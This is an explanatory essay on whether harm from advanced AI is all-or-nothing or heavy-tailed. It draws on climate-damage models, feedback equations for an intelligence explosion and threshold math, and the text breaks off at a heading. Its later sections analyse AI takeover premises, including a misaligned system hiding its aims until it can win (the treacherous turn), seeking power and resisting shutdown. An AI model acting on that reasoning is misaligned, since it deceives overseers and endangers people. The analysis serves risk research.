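# Is harm from advanced AI all-or-nothing or spread along a heavy tail?

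## What does it mean for harm to be heavy-tailed or bimodal?

A probability distribution of harm gives the probability of each level of damage from a hazard, from none to the worst case. Its shape can matter as much as its average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large harms are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. In a bimodal distribution, outcomes cluster around two separate levels of harm, with little probability between them. Economists who study climate change mostly work with a continuous range of losses and worry about its extreme end. Many writers on advanced AI instead consider two outcomes, roughly fine and catastrophic, and argue about the probability of catastrophe.

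*The Effects of Climate Change on GDP in the 21st Century* (Shirley and Swanson, 2025), a working paper of the US Congressional Budget Office, gives a typical climate forecast. It estimates that warming after 2024 will leave American output in 2100 about 4% lower on average than it would otherwise have been, with a 5% chance that output will be at least 21% lower and a similar chance that it will be at least 6% higher. Every loss in between also has some probability.

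People often describe the danger from AI with a single number. A personal essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, gives what it calls an extremely simplified version of the standard story. Someone builds an immensely powerful AI. If people have solved the alignment problem (roughly, making such a system pursue what humans want), the result is close to utopia, and if they have not, everyone dies. Anyone who accepts this story can summarize the danger as "p(doom)", the probability that everyone dies. A graph of how good the future will be is then bimodal, with one peak near 0% of the possible value and another near 100%. The essay's author expects the future to remain a compromise between many parties and draws a much smoother curve.

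A forecast can be reported as a single probability without being bimodal. Shirley and Swanson's 5%, for example, is the chance that the loss exceeds a chosen threshold. Someone could label a 21% loss "doom" and report a p(doom) of 5%, even though the distribution of losses has no gap at that threshold. The all-or-nothing view also requires that outcomes between fine and catastrophic be very unlikely.

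### Densities, tails and peaks

For a quantity that varies continuously, such as dollars lost, the *density* is the probability per unit. Suppose a fire will cost anything from nothing to $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The density is then 1% per million dollars, so the chance of a loss between $20 million and $30 million is 10%. The *exceedance probability*, written P(X > x), is the chance that the harm X is larger than x. For this fire, P(X > $80 million) is 20%.

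The tail of a distribution is its far end, and it is thin or heavy depending on how fast the exceedance probability, P(X > x), falls as x grows. A thin tail falls exponentially or faster. For example, if a hazard's severity, in hundreds of deaths, follows P(X > x) = e^(-x), the chance of more than 1,000 deaths (x = 10) is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of more than 2,000 is about 1 in 485 million. A heavy tail falls more slowly. The standard example is the *power law*, with P(X > x) proportional to x^(-a). The exponent a is the *tail index*, and a smaller index makes extreme values more likely. If P(X > x) = x^(-a) for x of 1 or more, an index of 1 gives a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding x = 10 and a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding x = 20, while an index of 2 gives chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 400.

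In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how much the choice of probability curve can matter. He fitted two curves to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He made the curves agree at 3°C and 4.5°C, then compared the probabilities they gave for other temperatures.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Power law (heavy tail) | Normal curve (thin tail) |
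|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The power law here has a tail index of about 3. At 10°C the two curves differ by a factor of 20,000, although they match at the two points Weitzman used to fit them. He called any such exercise above 4.5°C "little more than conjectural speculation", and the science has since narrowed the range. The *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) of the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a best estimate of 3°C and a 90% range of 2–5°C. If half of the remaining 10% lies above 5°C, the chance of exceeding 5°C is 5%, compared with about 11% under Weitzman's power law.

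Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, counted both the power law and the log-normal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of the quantity) as heavy-tailed. By the same test, any distribution with a maximum is thin-tailed. Deaths cannot exceed the roughly 8 billion people alive, so people who call the death tolls of disasters heavy-tailed can only mean the range below that limit. A *capped power law* handles the limit by counting every larger harm as the maximum. With a tail index of 0.5 and a smallest disaster of 1,000 deaths, the uncapped curve gives a chance of (8,000,000)^(-0.5), or about 1 in 2,800, of exceeding 8 billion deaths. The capped curve assigns all of that probability to the death of everyone.

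A *point mass* is a positive probability on one exact outcome. The *two-point model*, the simplest version of the AI story, has two point masses, a loss L with probability p and no loss otherwise. If L is 8 billion deaths and p is 10%, the exceedance probability is 10% for one death, for a million deaths and for seven billion. The exceedance curve is flat across this range because the model gives no probability to outcomes between zero and 8 billion deaths. A *bimodal* distribution can be less extreme. For example, it might give an 85% chance of fewer than a million deaths, a 10% chance of more than seven billion, and a 5% chance of something in between. The curve then falls slightly, from 15% at a million deaths to 10% at seven billion.

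A *mixture* combines two or more processes, each with its own probability and shape. A mixture of two processes can have a single peak. Suppose half of all repair bills follow a bell curve centred on $10 million and half follow one centred on $13 million, both with a standard deviation of $2 million. The combined curve has one peak, because equally wide bell curves mixed in equal proportions form two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If the second centre were $20 million, there would be two peaks. Mixing can also make a tail heavier. Shirley and Swanson averaged bell curves with the same centre and different widths, which puts more probability at the extremes than a single bell curve does.

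The distribution of harm can therefore be both heavy-tailed and bimodal. For example, there could be a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that harm follows a power law well short of extinction.

### The climate model in two steps

Climate economists usually estimate the range of possible losses by first estimating the range of possible warming. Shirley and Swanson started with the IPCC's results from running 21 emissions scenarios through two simplified climate models. They fitted a log-normal curve to each of the 42 sets of results and averaged the curves with equal weight. Their distribution for 2100 has a mean of 3.0°C above the 1850–1900 level, with a 90% chance of warming between 1.9°C and 4.2°C.

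The second step is a *damage function*, a formula that turns each temperature into a loss. For the most widely used model, DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, set the share of world output lost at 0.003467 × T², where T is warming in °C since pre-industrial times. The loss is about 3.1% of output at 3°C and 12.5% at 6°C. Because the loss always rises with temperature, the ends of Shirley and Swanson's range of warming give the ends of the range of losses: about 1.3% at 1.9°C and about 6.1% at 4.2°C. Warming at the top of the range is 2.2 times that at the bottom, but the damage is almost five times as large.

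Six per cent is far below Shirley and Swanson's own 21%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one is for the world and the other for the United States, and they start from different baselines. But Shirley and Swanson also treated the second step, from warming to output, as uncertain. They drew on 15 studies that disagree about how much a given amount of warming affects output, whereas the DICE calculation treats a single damage function as known. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the damage function the most contested object in this kind of modelling.

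Squaring also makes the tail heavier. If warming followed a power law with index 3, a loss proportional to T² would follow one with index 1.5, because the loss exceeds a given size exactly when warming exceeds a threshold proportional to the square root of that size. Doubling the loss threshold would then divide the probability of exceeding it by about 2.8, whereas doubling the temperature threshold would divide it by 8. Losses can't exceed 100%, which the DICE formula reaches at about 17°C. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), which compares several damage functions, therefore limits losses to 100% of a country's output in any year.

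Weitzman, best known for a "dismal theorem" under which heavy tails can make expected losses infinite, thought the quadratic damage formula greatly understated losses at high temperatures. An earlier version of DICE estimated that 10°C of warming would reduce output by 19%. He calculated that, with 2% annual growth for two centuries, people would still be 44 times as rich as today, instead of 55 times. He acknowledged that the formula was never meant for such temperatures. But he argued that a heavy tail in warming has little effect on the economics unless damages also rise steeply with temperature.

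The smoothness of the damage curve is a modelling choice. Tipping points, such as the large-scale release of carbon from thawing permafrost, might bring abrupt changes. To account for them in DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, added one percentage point of lost output at 3°C, but they kept the curve smooth. They warned that it does not reflect possible threshold damages and that they had calibrated it only up to 4°C. The curve is still used, for instance in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026).

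A real threshold could turn smooth uncertainty about temperature into a bimodal distribution of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that crossing 4.2°C triggered a collapse costing a further 30% of output. Shirley and Swanson's warming distribution gives a 5% probability of exceeding that temperature, so losses would have a 5% chance of being above 36% and would otherwise be below about 6%, with nothing in between.

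### From climate to AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a conditional case for sorting futures into two classes. He was writing about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the concept is most helpful when the plausible futures divide fairly cleanly into a very good group and a very bad one, and less useful when many scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in how good they are. He leaned towards two classes because he thought extinction was "quite dichotomous" and many good enough civilisations might move towards the best possible state over time. MacAskill and Assadi reject the claim, which they call Dichotomy, that the value of the long-run future is very strongly bimodal whatever we do.

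An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse, would be one of the very bad scenarios on most accounts. But Bostrom was writing about the whole future of civilisation, so his remark has no bearing on how much damage the next faulty AI system will do. People who argue about "the distribution of AI harm" easily confuse the two subjects.

People who call AI harm heavy-tailed or bimodal may be describing any of three distributions. The first is the severity of single incidents, such as a cyberattack or a failed medical device, measured in deaths or dollars. The second is the overall outcome for humanity across possible futures. Only one of those futures will happen, so nobody can estimate the shape of this distribution by counting. The third is the spread of opinion among experts, where each data point is one person's stated probability.

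The distributions of incident costs, outcomes for humanity, and expert opinion can have very different shapes, as an invented example shows. Suppose the cost of AI incidents follows a power law with tail index 1, starting at $1 million. Of 1,000 incidents, about 100 will cost more than $10 million, about ten more than $100 million, and about one more than $1 billion. Suppose also that humanity has a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of flourishing, with nothing in between, and that 100 experts all put the chance of extinction between 5% and 15%, most of them near 10%. Only the outcome for humanity is bimodal. Incident costs have a single peak at the low end and a heavy tail, and expert estimates form a single narrow peak.

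If only the experts' views change, so that half put the risk at 1% and half at 90%, opinion becomes bimodal, with an average of 45.5% that nobody holds. Humanity's prospects stay the same. An outsider also couldn't tell from these answers what distribution of harm the experts have in mind. Both groups might be picturing a continuous range of harms and reporting the chance of passing some threshold.

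If every expert accepts the two-point model with the same loss and they disagree only about p, averaging their forecasts gives another two-point model, with the average p. When experts forecast a continuous quantity instead, their disagreement affects the shape of the pooled distribution. Weitzman's 2009 paper pooled 22 published distributions of climate sensitivity, naively treating them as equally credible, and found about a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7°C and about a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. The tail of such a distribution reflects both the uncertainty within each study and the disagreement between studies, and we can't separate the two using the pooled curve alone.

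### The choice of scale

The same set of possible outcomes can have one peak or two, depending on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose a global disaster could kill any number of people from zero to 8 billion, with every death toll equally likely except for some extra probability on 8 billion. Measured in deaths, the only peak is at 8 billion, and 7.9 billion is close to it. But if survivors would rebuild, those two outcomes are at opposite ends in terms of the long-run future, because only one leaves a civilisation. Measured that way, the distribution has two peaks, one for survival and one for extinction. MacAskill and Assadi describe a misaligned AI that disempowers humanity but conserves the species, as humans have done with giant pandas. That future might be close to an ordinary one in deaths, but they place it near zero in value.

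A moral theory can by itself make outcomes cluster in value. Under what MacAskill and Assadi call bounded total utilitarianism, an outcome's value rises with total wellbeing but levels off at a ceiling. One function with this shape is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises from 0 towards 1 as wellbeing increases from zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, with a wellbeing of zero, and that otherwise total wellbeing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units. If value is the tanh of wellbeing, there is about a 77% chance of a value above 0.9, about an 11% chance of a value below 0.1, and only a 12% chance of anything in between.

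Charts of disasters often use logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the harm by ten, because severities range so widely. These axes also change the shape of the distribution. Shirley and Swanson's component distributions of warming are symmetric bell curves in the logarithm of temperature but have a longer tail on the hot side in degrees. A power law has a heavy tail, but if P(X > x) = x^(-a), the logarithm of X has an exponential tail, which counts as thin.

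The number of peaks can also depend on whether the axis is ordinary or logarithmic. The density per unit of ln x equals x times the density per unit of x, so a logarithmic axis raises the right side of the graph relative to the left. Suppose 90% of disasters come from a process that kills 100 people on average and 10% from one that kills a million on average, each with an exponential distribution. On an ordinary axis, the combined density falls steadily as deaths increase from zero, with no second peak. On a logarithmic axis, it has two clear peaks, at about 100 deaths and about a million, and the valley between them is more than 200 times lower than the smaller peak.

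The opposite happens to the two-point model, which appears on a logarithmic axis as a single spike at 8 billion deaths. Zero has no logarithm, so the chart can't show the 90% chance of no deaths. Exceedance probabilities don't depend on the axis. In the example with two kinds of disaster, the chance that a disaster kills more than 10,000 people is 9.9% whether the axis is linear or logarithmic.

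## What kinds of process produce each shape?

Feedback can turn bell-shaped uncertainty about a cause into heavy-tailed uncertainty about its effect. Global warming is the best-known example. A warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight. The initial warming therefore causes further warming.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, reduced this process to one equation. If nothing else changed, a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Call this S0, and let f be the share of the total warming S that feedbacks supply. Then S = S0 + fS, which rearranges to

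S = S0 / (1 − f).

To illustrate the effect, Roe and Baker assumed that f follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of climate models. Equal steps in f produce very unequal steps in warming.

| Feedback f | Standard deviations from the mean | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | −2 | 2.0°C |
| 0.52 | −1 | 2.5°C |
| 0.65 | 0 | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 | +1 | 5.5°C |
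| 0.91 | +2 | 13.3°C |

Roe and Baker's parameters give a 90% range of 2.1–8.8°C, compared with 2–5°C in the IPCC's 2021 assessment. The lower ends nearly agree, but the chance of exceeding 5°C is about 20% with Roe and Baker's parameters and roughly 5% with the IPCC's range.

At high enough temperatures, the tail is a power law with index 1. Warming exceeds x when f lies between 1 − 1.2/x and 1, and doubling x halves the width of that interval, which eventually halves the probability too. Any smooth distribution of f with some probability density at f = 1, not just a bell curve, gives the same index. But the power law appears only at absurdly high temperatures. Between 10°C and 20°C, the exceedance probability falls by a factor of almost four, whereas the power law would give a factor of two. And if f could never exceed 0.9, warming could never exceed 12°C and there would be no heavy tail.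 At temperatures that matter, the equation mainly explains why the distribution is so skewed towards high warming.

Roe and Baker also argued that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of warming. Hannart and colleagues (2009) replied that, within the same framework, reducing the spread in f reduces the uncertainty about warming almost proportionally. Both claims have some support. Cutting the standard deviation of f from 0.13 to 0.10 lowers the chance of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C only from 20% to 18%, but it shrinks the 90% range to 2.3–6.5°C.

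The bell curve also gives f about a 0.4% chance of being 1 or more, where each round of warming would cause at least as much further warming. For those values, the equation gives infinite or negative warming. Roe and Baker called such values "unphysical" and in effect ignored them.

### Feedback that can pass its critical value

AI systems already help to build their successors, and if they help enough, each improvement will arrive sooner than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and argues from preliminary evidence that software advances alone could cause one.

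In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, framed the question in terms of r, the returns to software research. This is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles, so r is 2 if efficiency quadruples.

The threshold at r = 1 comes from a growth model by the economist Charles Jones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the version for AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. The speed of improvement is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is larger the faster ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, so the speed is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates if that exponent is above 1, which happens when r = λ/β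 is above 1.

Suppose there is no duplication and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. At r = 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows. At r = 2, each takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months.

Nobody expects a real system to do that. Ord points out that improvements come in generations, each of which takes time to design and train. He describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, reaching infinity at four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the machines are only 64 times as fast as at the start after four years, and about 260,000 times as fast after five years. Ord expects growth to speed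 up for a while, settle at a fast exponential rate once the generations can't get any shorter, and then level off at some ceiling.

### How close is AI research to the threshold?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r at about 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling each year. While AI does only part of the research, whether progress will accelerate depends on both r and how much research effort increases as AI improves. On the paper's figures, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raises research effort by more than about 15%.

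Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual productivity gain at about 9% for each point of improvement in a model's score. They based this on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, and on a 16-point rise in the scores of Anthropic's models. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, so on this evidence AI research was below the threshold.

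The conclusion is fragile, though. Nine per cent is an average, and they think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19%, which is above the threshold. The estimate of r matters as much. They cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. With the same growth in inputs, that rate would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, so even the average gain would exceed it.

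Newer evidence points to a stronger effect. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They also infer that each point on the capabilities index must recently have been adding more to research than earlier points did. Cunningham and colleagues found that how much each point adds was the hardest quantity to measure.

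That factor applies to the overall pace of progress, which is different from the output of individual researchers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, although others at METR disagreed.

We can't tell from a speed-up of 1.7 whether r is above 1. A tool that permanently doubled every researcher's output would raise the pace of progress once and leave it there. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI's own improvement keeps raising the pace, even without more chips or staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But bottlenecks may appear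 later. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that some algorithmic improvements help mainly at larger scales of training. If so, better algorithms would eventually stop helping until companies had more chips.

### From a threshold to two clusters

Uncertainty about r can produce two clusters of outcomes even if r has a single-peaked distribution. Suppose r follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose also that AI does all the research, that efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, and that it can't improve by more than a factor of a million. The middle column shows efficiency after three years under Jones's equation without duplication. In the right-hand column, the ceiling on improvement is uncertain and equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten range between 100 and a million.

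| Improvement after three years | Ceiling at a million | Ceiling uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 times | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 100 to 1,000 times | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 times | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 to just under a million times | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| A million times | 4.4% | 0% |

With a known ceiling, the distribution has a second cluster. Every path that would have gone above a million ends at a million instead, so the top outcome is about ten times as likely as the whole range just below it. The uncertain ceiling removes that cluster and leaves a long tail. The argument for two clusters therefore requires both a threshold and a reason to think that all runaway paths end in about the same place. The two clusters also partly reflect the choice of date, since at r = 1, efficiency would reach the same ceiling after about 12 and a half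 years.

There are good reasons to doubt that all runaway paths end in the same place. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI greatly improves some parts of its own training but not others. Suppose two steps each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computation at all, overall efficiency would only double. Acceleration could begin, stop at a bottleneck and begin again when AI learned to help with the remaining step. Ord also lists several ceilings at different heights, including limits on chips, neural networks and training data.

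### From capability to harm

Two clusters of capability need not give two clusters of harm, because the same capability can cause very different amounts of damage. A highly capable system might be under good or bad control, and its users might want medicines or weapons. Suppose economic losses centre on $10 billion in a slow world and $1 trillion in a runaway world. Suppose also that losses in each world follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. The centres are then two powers of ten apart, less than the three needed for separate peaks, so the combined distribution has one peak on that axis, however cleanly the two worlds differ in capability.

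The shape of harm also depends on which capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve AI algorithms from the broad skills that affect the rest of the economy. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so the narrow skills could accelerate while the broad ones improve steadily. They expect a narrow acceleration to come first, though it could spread to the broad skills if, for instance, the systems discovered a much more efficient way of learning.

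A fast transition might still push harm towards the extremes. Cunningham and colleagues note that sudden increases in capability leave less time to put safeguards in place, and Ord notes that larger jumps between models would deny society the chance to learn from moderately powerful ones. Both points are reasons to expect more harm from a fast transition, but they don't by themselves rule out moderate harm. That would take a further argument, such as the claim that a capable enough misaligned system would take over completely.

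### Systems with two stable states

Harm can jump if a system has two stable states. Suppose a ball rests in the left of two valleys. As the landscape gradually tilts, the ball moves only slightly until the left valley disappears, and then it rolls all the way to the right one. If the landscape's height at position x is x⁴/4 − x²/2 − αx, where α is the tilt, the left valley disappears when α reaches about 0.385. The ball then rolls from x = −0.58 and comes to rest at x = 1.15. If harm depends on the resting position, no outcome falls between those two points, even though the tilt changed smoothly. Undoing the last bit of tilt doesn't bring the ball back, because the right valley remains until α falls to −0.385.

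Perrier (2025) applied this kind of mathematics to AI in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. The tilt becomes a control parameter, which might represent computing resources, a system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. The loss is zero until the parameter passes a critical value, at which point the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Because the parameter fluctuates at random, the distribution of loss has a point mass at zero and, Perrier argues, a heavy tail.

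His working example, x³ − αx, lacks the two stable states. It has one valley when α is positive and none when α is negative, so the system has no safe state to settle in below the threshold. Just above the threshold, the valley is close to x = 0, so the system doesn't jump either.

His main theorem has a more serious problem. According to the theorem, the probability of an extreme loss is effectively the probability of crossing the threshold, and if the jump follows a power law near the threshold, so does the tail of the loss. His proof allows the jump either to grow with distance past the threshold or to become infinite at the threshold itself, and these two cases behave quite differently.

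The first case is growth with distance. In Perrier's example, the state moves in proportion to the square root of the distance d. He suggests measuring loss by the size of the state or by its square, which makes loss proportional to √d or to d. If the chance of exceeding a distance d is e^(-d), the chance of a loss greater than y is e^(-y²) or e^(-y) respectively, and both tails are thin. Either measure gives a heavy tail only if the control parameter already has one. A steeper loss function can thicken the tail. A loss of d², for example, gives e^(-√y), which counts as heavy but is not a power law. Loss follows a power law only if the parameter does too.

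If loss is instead infinite at the threshold and falls as d^(-k) with distance d past it, loss exceeds y only when the parameter is within y^(-1/k) of the threshold. Perrier's proof reverses this inequality and includes the values farther away instead. With the inequality corrected, the chance of a loss greater than y is roughly proportional to y^(-1/k), a power law with tail index 1/k. This requires some probability density just past the threshold, but the parameter itself need not have a heavy tail. Roe and Baker's equation has the same structure with k = 1, except that f approaches its critical value from below, so its tail index is 1.

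For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, every distance past it from 0 to 1 is equally likely once it is crossed, and deaths equal one million divided by that distance. The chance of more than 10 million deaths is then 1%, and of more than 100 million, 0.1%. The chance of crossing is still an upper limit on the chance of any larger loss, so Perrier's practical advice to keep the parameter away from the threshold remains sound. But for more than 100 million deaths, that limit is 100 times the actual chance. It is also hard to see why an AI system barely past a threshold should do more damage than one far beyond it.

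### How a cap creates a point mass

Capping a smooth power law can put a substantial probability on the death of everyone. Suppose there is a probability p of at least m deaths, and that beyond m the chance of exceeding x deaths is p × (x/m)^(-a). If only M people are alive, the chance that everyone dies is the chance that the uncapped curve gives to more than M deaths:

p × (M/m)^(-a).

Let p be 10%, m one million and M 8 billion, so that M/m is 8,000.

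| Tail index a | More than 1 billion deaths | Everyone dies | More than 4 billion, but not everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.20% |
| 0.5 | 0.32% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

With an index of 0.25, the death of everyone is more than five times as likely as all the outcomes in which more than half of humanity dies but someone survives. This is because the cap puts the rest of the tail at a single point, extinction, just as the ceiling on software efficiency collected the runaway paths. It requires no special mechanism for extinction. For any index below 1, extinction is still more likely than all those other outcomes combined.

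A cap of this kind assumes that a process strong enough to kill 8 billion people on the uncapped curve would reach everyone. A pandemic might run out of people to infect before it reached remote islands, and starvation would ease as the population fell. The probability might then collect at deaths of 90% or 99% of humanity, which would look almost the same as extinction on a chart of deaths but would leave survivors. An adversary that searched for survivors would not be limited in these ways.

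The result also depends strongly on the tail index, and averaging the results for each possible index gives a different answer from using the average index. If the three indices in the table are equally likely, the chance that everyone dies is about 0.39%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the index is 0.25. Using the average index, 0.58, would give only about 0.05%.

### Mixtures of processes

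A mixture of processes can have both shapes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a process that kills everyone, and that otherwise harm follows the capped power law above with an index of 1. For any number of deaths x from one million up to the cap, the chance of exceeding it is

1% + 99% × 10% × (1 million / x).

| Deaths | Power law alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 10% | 10.9% |
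| More than 10 million | 1% | 2.0% |
| More than 100 million | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| More than 1 billion | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Everyone | 0.001% | 1.001% |

Under the mixture, the probability that harm exceeds a given level falls roughly like a power law at first, then flattens at about 1%. The power law describes nearly all the harm at the lower end, while the separate process accounts for nearly all the probability at the upper end. Extinction is about 800 times as likely as under the power law alone.

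Experience with smaller disasters would hardly reveal the difference. The chance of 1 million to 10 million deaths is 9% under the power law alone and 8.9% under the mixture. Someone could therefore measure the power law accurately from disasters of that size and still have almost no evidence about the 1%. Estimating the 1% would require knowing whether a separate process exists and how likely it is to begin.

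## Why do many arguments for AI catastrophe imply all-or-nothing outcomes?

The best-known candidate for a separate process that kills everyone is an AI takeover. Bostrom made the classic case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the strongest current one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Even critics of that book, such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom. The argument has roughly seven premises:

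1. Companies will build AI systems that are far more capable than people at planning, research and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with ours. Intelligence alone doesn't prevent this, since a very intelligent system could have almost any goal (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis").
3. Such systems will have reason to seek power, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal ("instrumental convergence").
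4. **The contest for control will have a winner.**
5. **A system that expects people to stop it will wait until it would succeed.**
6. **People can't correct the first failure of a sufficiently capable system.**
7. **A system in control that is indifferent to people has no reason to stop at partial harm.**

The first three premises affect how likely a catastrophe is, while the four in bold rule out intermediate levels of harm. Someone could accept that powerful AI systems will seek power against our wishes and still expect anything from minor sabotage to a long war.

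The argument doesn't depend on the feedback in AI research that could produce an intelligence explosion. The fictional scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* deliberately uses systems that can't improve themselves much until well after humanity has lost control, according to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book.

### A contest with one winner

A small advantage can decide a long contest. Suppose people and an AI system each hold 50 of the world's 100 units of resources and repeatedly compete for one unit at a time. If the AI has a 51% chance of winning each round, and play continues until one side has everything, it has an 88% chance of taking all 100 units.

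This game is all-or-nothing because its rules allow no other ending. It takes about 1,900 rounds on average to end, and both sides hold some of the resources until then. If each side became harder to beat as it shrank, the resources could stay divided for much longer, and real opponents can also agree to stop.

The contest might also involve many AIs. Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, compares a world dominated by one AI to a world where many AIs compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance. Millidge thinks the balance is more likely because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and the leading competitors are closely matched.

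But a balance among AI systems may not protect people. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that several superintelligences could police each other. They argue that people would have only one chance to make the scheme work, and that nobody knows how to make any of the systems care about us. In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne consider a case in which people survive because misaligned systems are locked in stable conflict, but they doubt the balance would last, since one temporary imbalance could end it.

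Even if a contest for control between people and AI has a clear winner, the amount of harm could vary widely. People might keep control after a war that killed 100 million, or lose it almost without violence.

### Waiting for a strong position

Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for a system that cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. People would shut down or retrain a weak system that rebelled, so a misaligned system does better by waiting. If every misaligned system follows this strategy, the first attempt people see is one that succeeds.

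However, a system that waits may lose its opportunity to take control. Suppose an attempt now has a 10% chance of success, an attempt in a year would have a 95% chance, and the system cares only about succeeding. It should wait unless it expects a greater than 89% chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime. The risk might be that high, because developers could retrain the system or replace it with a successor that has different goals, or a rival could take control first. The system might then make an attempt that it expects to fail.

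According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early AI safety arguments often assumed that there would be no public but survivable display of misalignment before a catastrophe. The essay argues that this assumption is weaker now, partly because developers keep changing their models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and partly because AI capabilities are so uneven.

AI systems can also misjudge their chances of success and attack too early. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that faulty AI could guarantee warning shots. If 50 misaligned systems each have an independent 2% chance of attacking too early, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that the systems of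 the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

Premature attempts could cause any amount of damage, so they would fill in the middle of the distribution. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that a superintelligence wouldn't give people a warning, but that weaker AI might cause a disaster first, for example by helping a terrorist make a bioweapon that "decimates the population". They deny only that harm rises in proportion to capability, writing that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Their view therefore implies both smaller disasters from weaker systems and extinction from superintelligence.

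### A first failure that nobody can correct

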